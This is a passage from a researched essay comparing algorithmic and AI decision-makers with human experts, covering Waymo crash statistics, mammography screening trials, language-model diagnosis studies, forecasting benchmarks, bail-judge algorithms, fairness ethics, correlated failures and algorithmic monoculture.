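$$n = \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), published this figure for RAND, an American research institute. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, as Paddock told GlobalSpec. Waymo alone has since passed 200 million.

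A death raises the requirement without making it impossible to meet. The fleet now has to show that one death *or fewer* would have been unlikely at the human rate, so the equation becomes

$$e^{-\lambda n}(1 + \lambda n) = 0.05$$

and $\lambda n$ rises from 3 to 4.74. The same reasoning extends to further deaths:

| Deaths so far | $\lambda n$ | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
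| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

If a company says it has fixed its software enough that an earlier fatal crash no longer counts, it should also discard the miles driven with the old software.

Even a much safer fleet could easily fail this test. A fleet with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of having none. It would need to drive roughly 1.8 billion miles to have about an 80% chance of showing that it beats the benchmark. The calculation also assumes that the fleet drives in the same conditions as people do. The 1.09 figure covers every kind of road and weather, so a taxi service that keeps to city streets needs a benchmark for those streets.

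Comparing a fleet of autonomous vehicles with human drivers takes fewer miles when the harm being measured is more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the fleet's injury rate is no higher. A fleet that causes fewer injuries may not cause fewer deaths, because fatal crashes may have different causes from crashes that cause minor injuries.

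### Testing whether experts know something extra

An expert can be less accurate than an algorithm and still have useful information that it lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for this, which uses pairs of cases that are identical in every fact available to the algorithm. Any algorithm using only those facts has to treat them alike. If the expert treats them differently, and is right more often than chance would explain, the expert must be using other information.

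The test swaps the expert's two decisions in a random half of the pairs, counts the errors, and repeats this many times. If the decisions carry no extra information, swapping should make no difference on average. If the real decisions have fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled versions, the expert probably has extra information.

The team applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Doctors had to decide whether to admit them or send them home. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. About 42% of the patients turned out to need admission, because they required urgent treatment, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back.

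| Rule | Patients admitted | Accuracy | Share admitted of those who needed it | Share sent home of those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The last rule is by far the most accurate, but few hospitals would accept it, because of every 1,000 patients it would send home about 113 who needed care, compared with about 4 for the doctors. The rule with a threshold of 1 compares well with the doctors, since it misses almost as few patients who need care and admits fewer who could have gone home.

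Among 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions increased the number of errors in 42 pairs and reduced it in 2. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, so the doctors seem to have had information beyond the nine facts. Alur and colleagues suggest that they may have known whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. Doctors can ask about these drugs, but the score doesn't include them.

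The test assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome, which is doubtful here. Urgent treatment in hospital counts as evidence that a patient needed admission, but only admitted patients can receive it, so admitting someone could make the decision look right. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist usually decides on the treatment, and that the data record which discharged patients came back. This reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

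The result also applies only to algorithms limited to those nine facts. A program that read the whole medical record might already have data on the blood thinners. People with extra information also don't always use it well, as the bail judges' overrides showed. A hospital could add blood thinners to the score and run the test again to see how much of the doctors' advantage remained.

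## What comparisons between machines and experts have found

The largest comparison so far is between Waymo's driverless taxis and the people who drive in the same cities. By the end of June 2026, the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they were in 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance. The company has an interest in the result, but it uses crash reports that it must file with the federal government, and it publishes the data for others to check.

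Waymo publishes each reduction both as a percentage and as a number of crashes, so we can work out roughly how many there were:

| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three crashes are few enough for luck to matter. At the usual 95% confidence level, a count of three is compatible with a true average between 0.6 and 8.8. The real reduction could therefore be anywhere from 85% to 99%, even if the human figure is exactly right.

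Waymo's previous release, which covered about 220 million miles through March 2026, also implies three serious crashes. Over the next 51 million miles, human drivers would have had about eight serious crashes, and Waymo's cars apparently had none. Waymo's count could still rise, because the company marks a crash "unknown" until it gets the police report and classes it as serious only if the report confirms it.

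### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, leaving out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most. The resulting benchmark varies widely by city, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

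Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or the vehicles involved. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo's record counts its own cars, so it should be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes per mile. In this example, using the number of crashes instead would make a fleet that was exactly as safe as human drivers look twice as dangerous.

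People also fail to report many crashes to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the injury benchmark to match. This figure comes from a national estimate that may not hold in each city, but without any correction the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, compared with 82%. The benchmark for serious injuries has no such correction, which probably favours the human drivers.

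Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied these methods to 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmarks. Waymo attributed much of the intersection result to how its cars respond to drivers who run red lights, and acknowledged that the serious-injury result came from a small number of crashes. Waymo still uses these methods, so reviewers have examined how it calculates its newer figures but not the figures themselves.

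Insurance liability claims offer a check that doesn't rely on police reports. They also come closer to measuring fault, since a driver who runs into a stationary taxi seldom has a good claim against its owner. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues studied claims over 25.3 million driverless Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% less frequent than for human drivers, and bodily injury claims were 92% less frequent. Against drivers of recent cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains very little of the difference. Waymo took part in this study too, in collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so the results are not independent of the company.

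### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

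Companies had to report trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. The IIHS team therefore read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes. This method depends on the team's judgement. The results varied a lot by city, with reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, though the sample was small.

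Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property, so the two results don't directly conflict, but they suggest that the cars' advantage is smaller in minor collisions. IIHS also concluded that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies don't have to report their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

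Because the mileage was missing, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares types of crash instead of crash rates, so it shows how driverless cars crash but not how often. A much smaller share of driverless-car crashes than of human crashes involved only one vehicle or a turn across another vehicle's path. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Jang found no sign, in how the driverless cars were moving when they were struck, that abrupt braking had produced this difference by causing more drivers to hit them.

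Jang also measured the effect of empty cars, a problem that IIHS had identified but considered impossible to adjust for. About half of driverless crashes happen with no one in the car to injure. In one set of 167 driverless crashes, 28% caused an injury, compared with 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. Among driverless crashes with someone in the car, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

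An empty car has no occupants to injure, which benefits public safety but isn't evidence of better driving. This may explain only part of Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes. If its empty cars had been occupied, and injuries had risen in the same proportion as in Jang's data, the 183 injury crashes would have become about 285, still 72% fewer than the benchmark. This is a rough estimate, because Jang's crashes come from several companies and an earlier period. Waymo also points out that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

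### Who was at fault

Waymo's figures count crashes regardless of fault. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in Understanding AI, reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, and in another 24, something else hit a stationary or moving Waymo. Two involved no contact with the Waymo, and in four the fault was mixed or unclear. The Waymos' own mistakes were mostly stopping in the wrong place or for too long.

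Waymo wrote the reports that this review relied on, which probably affected its findings. Jang had a language model classify companies' crash narratives and checked its answers against separate data on which parts of the vehicles had touched. Of 26 crashes in which those data showed the driverless car striking another vehicle, the model identified only 7. Its answers tended to follow the company's framing, even though it was instructed to ignore fault. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but they work from the same text.

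One of the unclear cases shows how hard it can be to judge fault. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had come out quickly from between stopped cars, and her injuries were minor. The Waymo had been going 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past a 15 mph zone. Waymo says the car braked to 6 mph before impact, faster than a person could have. That may be true, but a careful driver passing a line of parents' cars might have been going slower to begin with.

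Crash rates can also miss harm that a driverless car helps to cause. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways drove onto one by mistake and stopped in the right lane. An SUV pulled out to get around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison leaves out this crash because it happened on a freeway, and would have anyway because nothing touched the Waymo. The no-contact rule is consistent, since police data also omit human-driven vehicles that nothing touched. But if driverless cars stop in strange places more often than people do, the rule hides a type of harm they cause more often. Passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't affect the crash rate either.

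### Which roads and which drivers

Quartz, summarizing a *Los Angeles Times* report, notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, and that critics want more independent evaluations. The IIHS study partly meets that demand, but the restriction to mapped urban roads still limits what the figures can show. None of the five areas gets much snow, and Waymo says it hasn't driven enough on freeways for a comparison there. The 95% result is for city streets in mild climates, and we can't assume it holds on icy country roads.

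Another dispute is about which human drivers to compare the cars with. Waymo's benchmark is the average of everyone who drives in an area, which is the right comparison for estimating how the total number of crashes changes when a Waymo replaces an average car. It doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

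If impaired and distracted drivers caused half of the 58 serious crashes expected of humans while driving very few of the miles, everyone else would have had about 29 over nearly the same distance. Waymo's three would still be 90% fewer. The difference would disappear only if impaired and distracted drivers caused nearly all serious crashes.

*How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, a report from Open Plans, a New York group that campaigns on street policy, argues that robotaxis should be compared with the professional drivers they would replace. It describes those drivers as safer than everyday drivers. Gothamist covered the report's claim that Waymos had crashes causing serious injury or death at 1.5 times the rate of New York's for-hire vehicles. The researchers have since cited "data discrepancies" in the city's figures, so that number isn't reliable.

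The statistical case that Waymos are more dangerous is weak. Miller (2026) points out in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that a third of it was one crash in San Francisco, in which a Tesla going 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light and one of those cars bumped an empty Waymo. The claim that professional drivers are safer than other drivers is also disputed. City Journal, an opinion magazine, cites research in which Uber and Lyft drivers in New York crashed slightly more often than other drivers, and yellow cab drivers more often still. The demand for a comparison with professional drivers is still reasonable, because a city licensing robotaxis is mainly choosing between them and human taxis.

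### Deaths

The San Francisco crash, in January 2025, killed a person in another car. At least two more fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymos. In September 2025, according to Understanding AI, a Waymo was turning into a parking lot when a motorcyclist hit it from behind and landed in front of another car. In August 2026, a driver in Dallas hit a man crossing the street and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way, according to Fox 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. Axios cites a *Forbes* report that the police found no one at fault.

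None of these crashes began with a Waymo running into someone, though we can't rule out that the turn contributed to the motorcyclist's death. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, estimated that Waymo would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average American driver. The company was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week at the time. By June 2026, it was driving more than four million miles a week. With three deaths, the rare-event calculation requires about 711 million miles, which the fleet would reach in the summer of 2028 at that pace if there were no more deaths. That test is too harsh in that it counts every death in a crash involving a Waymo, whereas the human rate counts each death once, however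 many vehicles were involved. It is also too lenient in that it uses the national rate instead of one for city streets.

The fall in serious injuries makes it likely that Waymo's cars also prevent deaths, since speeding and drunk driving contribute to both. But the evidence for fewer deaths is much weaker.

### Breast screening with one reading fewer

The best medical evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two methods of reading mammograms. In the standard arm, two radiologists read each scan. In the other arm, a program gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read scans scored 10. The program therefore replaced one of the two readings for most women, but a radiologist still read every scan.

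*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that screening with the AI program found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard arm. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with the program, and the share of women recalled for a false alarm was nearly the same, at 1.5% compared with 1.4%.

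Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't always a benefit. A better test is the number of *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next and often include those the readers missed. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*. That difference could be due to chance. The trial did show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, which is what it was designed to test.

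MASAI has a stronger design than any of the driving studies because it randomly assigned women to each kind of reading. Its main weakness is that it tested only one program, with experienced radiologists in one country. It also can't show how the program would have performed alone, because the radiologists who found the extra cancers could see the program's scores and marks.

### Written cases and real patients

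Language models have done much better than physicians on some written cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The physician or program started with a short description, then asked questions and ordered tests before giving a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, built on OpenAI's o3 model, was right about 80% of the time. The 21 physicians averaged 20%, and their tests cost more.

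Those physicians were generalists, and they could not consult colleagues, search engines or textbooks, though they would have with a baffling patient. The journal also publishes cases because they are unusual, and none of the patients in the exercise was healthy. A program could do well on these cases and still order too many tests for people with ordinary headaches.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues ran a test closer to clinical practice in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024, later revised). They gave OpenAI's o1 the records of real patients from a Boston emergency department and compared its diagnoses with those of two senior physicians. The model did at least as well as the physicians at each stage of care, and its lead was largest at the start, when the records contained the least information. But the physicians were also working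 from the written records. Someone else had already examined the patients and decided what to write down, and the model's diagnoses did not affect the patients' care.

Written cases supply details that a physician would otherwise have to get from the patient, which may account for much of the models' accuracy on them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave written medical scenarios to nearly 1,300 members of the public. Language models working directly from the scenarios named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who discussed the same scenarios with the same models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than people who didn't use the models. Participants often left out important details or failed to pick out the right suggestion.

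*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) is one of the largest studies of AI in real patient care. It compared clinicians with and without a language model that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible errors. The study covered 39,849 visits at Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The clinician always made the decision, so these results are evidence about the model as an aid, not as a replacement.

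OpenAI, which made the underlying model, helped run the study. The reviewers also judged care from the notes, and a tool that comments on notes might improve the notes more than the care. Patients' own reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. The models in all four studies are now well behind the best available, so today's would probably do better on the written cases, but better scores would not show whether patients would recover more often.

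### Forecasting events and hurricanes

The right answer to a forecasting question eventually becomes known, which is not always true in medicine. ForecastBench, introduced by Karger, Bastani and colleagues in a 2024 paper of the same name, asks people and language models to estimate the probabilities of future events, so no model can have seen the answers in training. The experts it compares models with are *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

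In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported a Brier score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The institute projected that models would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Developers have replaced the leading models several times since then, so the 2025 gap is a poor guide to the present one.

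One system had arguably closed the gap with superforecasters already. AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater, reported in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) that a language model system with access to news searches equalled the superforecasters on ForecastBench. On a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets, it was less accurate than the market price. But the average of its forecast and the price was more accurate than the price alone, so the forecast contained some information that the price didn't reflect.

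The comparison with humans is the weakest part of ForecastBench. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024 and later models answered different ones, so the organisers have to adjust the scores for difficulty. Some models are also given the current market price for certain questions, so part of their accuracy comes from the traders in those markets.

Hurricane forecasting allows a more direct comparison because the machine and the experts predict the same storms at the same time. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center write the official forecasts after looking at many computer models. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compares these with a Google DeepMind model's forecasts for the 2026 season through September 6. The model predicted the storms' paths more accurately, with average errors up to 30% smaller for forecasts five days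 ahead, and was about as accurate as the official forecasts on the storms' strength.

The exact percentage could change a lot in another year, because part of a single season contains few storms and successive forecasts of one storm tend to be wrong in the same direction. But the longer record also favours the model. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The center ranks the model among its best tools, so its forecasters can use the model's output in their own forecasts, yet they still trailed it in predicting storms' paths.

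In most of these comparisons, either a person made the final decision or no decision followed:

| Field | Measure | Human benchmark | Result | Did the machine act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Crashes with serious injury or death per mile | All drivers in the same areas | 95% fewer | Yes, with remote advice on request |
| Driving | Crashes that people would report to police, per mile | Human drivers in four cities | 68% fewer | Yes, with remote advice on request |
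| Driving | Bodily injury claims per mile | All insured drivers | 92% fewer | Yes, with remote advice on request |
| Breast screening | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Two radiologists | 6.4, against 5.0 | No, a radiologist read every scan |
| Diagnosis on paper | Correct answers in 304 hard cases | 21 physicians without reference works | 80%, against 20% | Yes, but with no patient |
| Primary care | Diagnostic errors | Clinicians without the tool | 16% fewer | No, the clinician decided |
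| World events | Brier score, October 2025 | Superforecasters | 0.101, against 0.081 (lower is better) | Yes, but nobody had to act on it |
| Hurricane paths | Forecast error, 2026 season to September 6 | Official forecasts | Up to 30% better at five days | It made the forecast, but people issued the official one |

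## What a better average leaves out

Suppose an expert and a machine each assess the same 10,000 patients. The expert is wrong about 600 of them and the machine about 400, and both are wrong about 150:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 9,150 | 250 |
| Expert wrong | 450 | 150 |

Replacing the expert with the machine would correct errors for 450 patients and introduce errors for 250 others. The total number of errors would fall by 200, but 700 people would get a different result.

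Most comparisons report only each side's total errors, here 600 for the expert and 400 for the machine, and not how many patients both got wrong. If the expert was also wrong about all 400 patients the machine got wrong, replacing the expert would spare 200 people and harm nobody. If the two were never wrong about the same patient, it would spare 600 and harm 400. The net gain is 200 either way, so it may not settle whether to replace the expert.

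### Before the event and after it

Before the assessments, a patient who knows nothing unusual about her own case has a 6% chance of an error with the expert and a 4% chance with the machine. This is true of all 10,000 patients, including the 250 whom the machine will fail. Everyone therefore has reason to prefer the machine if the choice is judged by the chances before the event (*ex ante*). Judging it after the event (*ex post*) means looking at who is harmed and how badly.

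Much of the debate between these views is among contractualists, philosophers who hold that an action is right only if one can justify it to each person affected. They don't let small benefits to many people add up to outweigh a grave harm to one. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) discusses a case from Johann Frick in which a virus will kill a million children. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, each child's prospects are worth 8 with the first vaccine and 9.99 with the second. Frick therefore favours the second. But about 1,000 children will then die, and death is worse than paralysis, so the ex post view favours the first.

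Rüger objects that Frick's ex ante view makes too much depend on ignorance. Suppose a villain will either kill one hostage, Zeta, or injure 25 others, lowering the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. A contractualist spares Zeta. Now suppose the hostages are in opaque boxes, so nobody knows which of the 26 would be killed. Each hostage's prospects are then worth 9.62 if the villain kills one and 9.52 if he injures 25, so Frick's view permits the killing. Rüger sees no reason why opaque boxes should change the answer.

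In the hospital, the two views conflict less than they might seem to. If all errors are equally bad, someone will suffer the same harm whichever option the hospital chooses, so the worst individual complaint is the same either way. The 250 can say that the expert would have served them well, but if the hospital keeps the expert, 450 people can say the same about the machine. Choosing the option with fewer errors then seems a fair way to break the tie, although a strict contractualist might object to counting people even here.

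Even if the machine is accepted, the people it harms still have claims. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers a farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a passing aeroplane. His risk beforehand was one in a million, so the ex ante view permits air travel. Endörfer argues that this view can justify compensating him only for that risk, when he should be compensated for the lost arm. By the same reasoning, a hospital could be right to adopt the machine and still owe compensation to the patients the machine fails. It would probably have to compensate all 400, because without an expert's assessment nobody would know which 250 the expert would have served well. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under.

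### Groups that do worse

The ex ante argument for the machine works only if everyone's prospects improve. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 patients belong to a minority, and the expert is wrong about 6% of the patients in each group. The machine is wrong about 280 of the other 9,000 patients, or 3.1%, and 120 of the minority, or 12%. Its total is still 400 errors, but it doubles a minority patient's risk of error, so she can object even before anyone has assessed her.

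*Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes research in which programs that read chest X-rays underdiagnosed women, Black patients and people with poor access to care. The underdiagnosis was worst for patients in more than one of these groups. Removing race from the records may not help, because neural networks can detect a patient's self-reported race in images where no human expert can see it.

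Human experts' errors also vary by group, so the relevant comparison is with how the expert treats the same group. Angelova and colleagues compared bail judges' release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same risk of misconduct. About a third of the judges had smaller racial disparities than the algorithm. Replacing the other judges with the algorithm could reduce unfairness, even though the algorithm is not perfectly fair.

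A hospital can also measure results by group and act on them. If it used the expert only for the 1,000 minority patients and the machine for everyone else, there would be 340 errors, fewer than if it used either one for all patients. But this requires enough patients in each group. If the machine is wrong about 6 of 50 patients, its true error rate for that group could be anywhere from 4.5% to 24%. The hospital also has to decide which groups to check, which is the reference class problem again.

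### Rarer but graver errors

An error count gives a missed heart attack and an unnecessary blood test the same weight. Suppose a missed emergency has a loss of 20 and any other error has a loss of 1. If 20 of the machine's 400 errors are missed emergencies and none of the expert's 600 are, the machine's total loss is 780 and the expert's is 600.

One remedy is to compare the harm that errors cause instead of the number of errors, but this doesn't always favour the expert. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, compared with 90% without the weighting. In Waymo's figures, the reduction is larger for crashes with serious injuries or deaths than for all injury crashes.

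Weighting can't correct for errors that never appear in the test. If a machine makes a catastrophic error on average once in 10,000 cases, a test of 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none. Contractualists would also object to adding up different people's losses at all.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

An average can hide large differences in skill among experts. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's figures from the median study comparing formulas with clinicians, in which formulas were right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%. If clinicians' accuracy followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, about 16% of them would beat the formula.

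The bail study shows how to look for such people. It covered 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being rearrested before the case ended. A lenient judge releases more high-risk defendants, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the algorithm would release the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

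The researchers used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges, as in the New York study, to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. For defendants below a given risk score, they plotted the misconduct rate among those each judge released against the share the judge released, then extended the trend to the point where everyone is released. Many judges had released nearly all the low-risk defendants, so the researchers did not have to extend the trend far.

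On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. The difference is within the margin of error, but it suggests that the judges' selection did very little to reduce misconduct overall.

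The 10% who beat the algorithm are about six judges, though given the margin of error, the number could be anywhere from almost none to about 13. Skill probably explains much of the variation, since judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well. The better judges outperformed a model trained to predict their decisions, the reverse of what Dawes found, so they seem to have used relevant facts that the model lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug problems and ability to pay, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more easily influenced by unrelated events. After they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points, according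 to a graph in NBER's summary.

Automating every decision would therefore improve decisions in most cases but worsen them in the best judges' courtrooms. A defendant who doesn't yet know which judge will hear the case still has reason to prefer the algorithm, and Conversable Economist would choose it for a loved one in that position. Letting the best judges keep deciding would be better still, but the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them reliably. Experience didn't predict skill, though former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. Fewer judges may outperform algorithms as the algorithms improve, since 95% of the judges did worse than a more sophisticated program.

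### Conditions the test did not cover

Distribution shift can reverse a comparison between a machine and an expert even if neither gets worse at any kind of case. Suppose the machine is wrong about 4% of familiar cases and 20% of unfamiliar ones, while the expert is wrong about 6% and 10%. The machine is more accurate overall if less than a sixth of the cases are unfamiliar, and less accurate if the share is higher.

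Waymo's record comes mostly from cities where its cars have driven extensively, but the company is expanding. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reports that Waymo has reached 15 US cities and that its cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared to handle. Unusual days can also cause trouble in familiar cities. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes cars that ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the holiday, and one that drove over a lit firework and caught fire.

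People also do worse in unfamiliar conditions, so a change in conditions favours the expert only if the machine's results deteriorate more. Regular monitoring can show whether this is happening if outcomes arrive soon enough. A taxi company learns about a blocked street within minutes, but a hospital may not learn about a missed cancer for years. The city in the bail study updated its algorithm several times using data on recent defendants. In March 2020, the pandemic ended in-person interviews, and the city temporarily stopped using the algorithm. This was easy because judges had always made the final decisions.

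### A hundred experts or a hundred copies

Suppose 100 experts each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day, independently of one another. Now replace them with 100 copies of one program that has a 1% chance each day of a fault that stops every copy. The expected number of failures is one a day in both cases:

| | Independent experts | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 |
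| Days with no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Days with ten or more failures | About 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
| Failures on the worst realistic day | A handful | 100 |

Most real groups are somewhere in between. If $N$ decision-makers each fail with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures of any two, the variance of the number of failures is

$$N p(1-p)\,\bigl[1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr]$$

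With 100 decision-makers, a correlation of only 0.1 makes the variance almost 11 times as large as it would be if failures were independent.

The copies have far fewer days with any failure, so they would be preferable if 100 failures at once were only 100 times as bad as one. Simultaneous failures are often worse than that, because 100 stalled taxis can block a city, while other cars can steer round a single one. On March 31, 2026, an outage in Wuhan affected at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu, and many stopped in the middle of roads. The police called it a "system failure", according to Reuters (2026). Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that passengers were stranded for hours. No injuries were reported, though videos showed some cars being hit from behind.

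### How a more accurate tool can lower overall quality

*Algorithmic monoculture* is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can lower the average quality of decisions even when nothing goes wrong and the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest applicant still available in its ranking. Suppose one applicant is outstanding and the others are equally ordinary. A firm's own recruiters rank her first 60% of the time, independently of the other firm's recruiters. A shared algorithm ranks her first 80% of the time. Whenever a ranking fails to put her first, it puts her last. These are a firm's chances of hiring her:

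| | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses recruiters | 42% | 36% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both adopt it, each has a 40% chance of hiring her, compared with 42% if both keep their recruiters. The chance that either firm hires her falls from 84% to 80%, because the second firm no longer evaluates her independently.

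Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such an algorithm exists for any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking.

The loss in this example is small and may be limited in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a bound on the loss in a hiring market with shared advice and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose "a grave risk" there, though it leaves the question open for other models. The loss also depends on there being a second assessment. A patient who will see only one doctor should want the more accurate assessment, but a second opinion adds little if both doctors rely on the same program.

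### How similar different models' errors are

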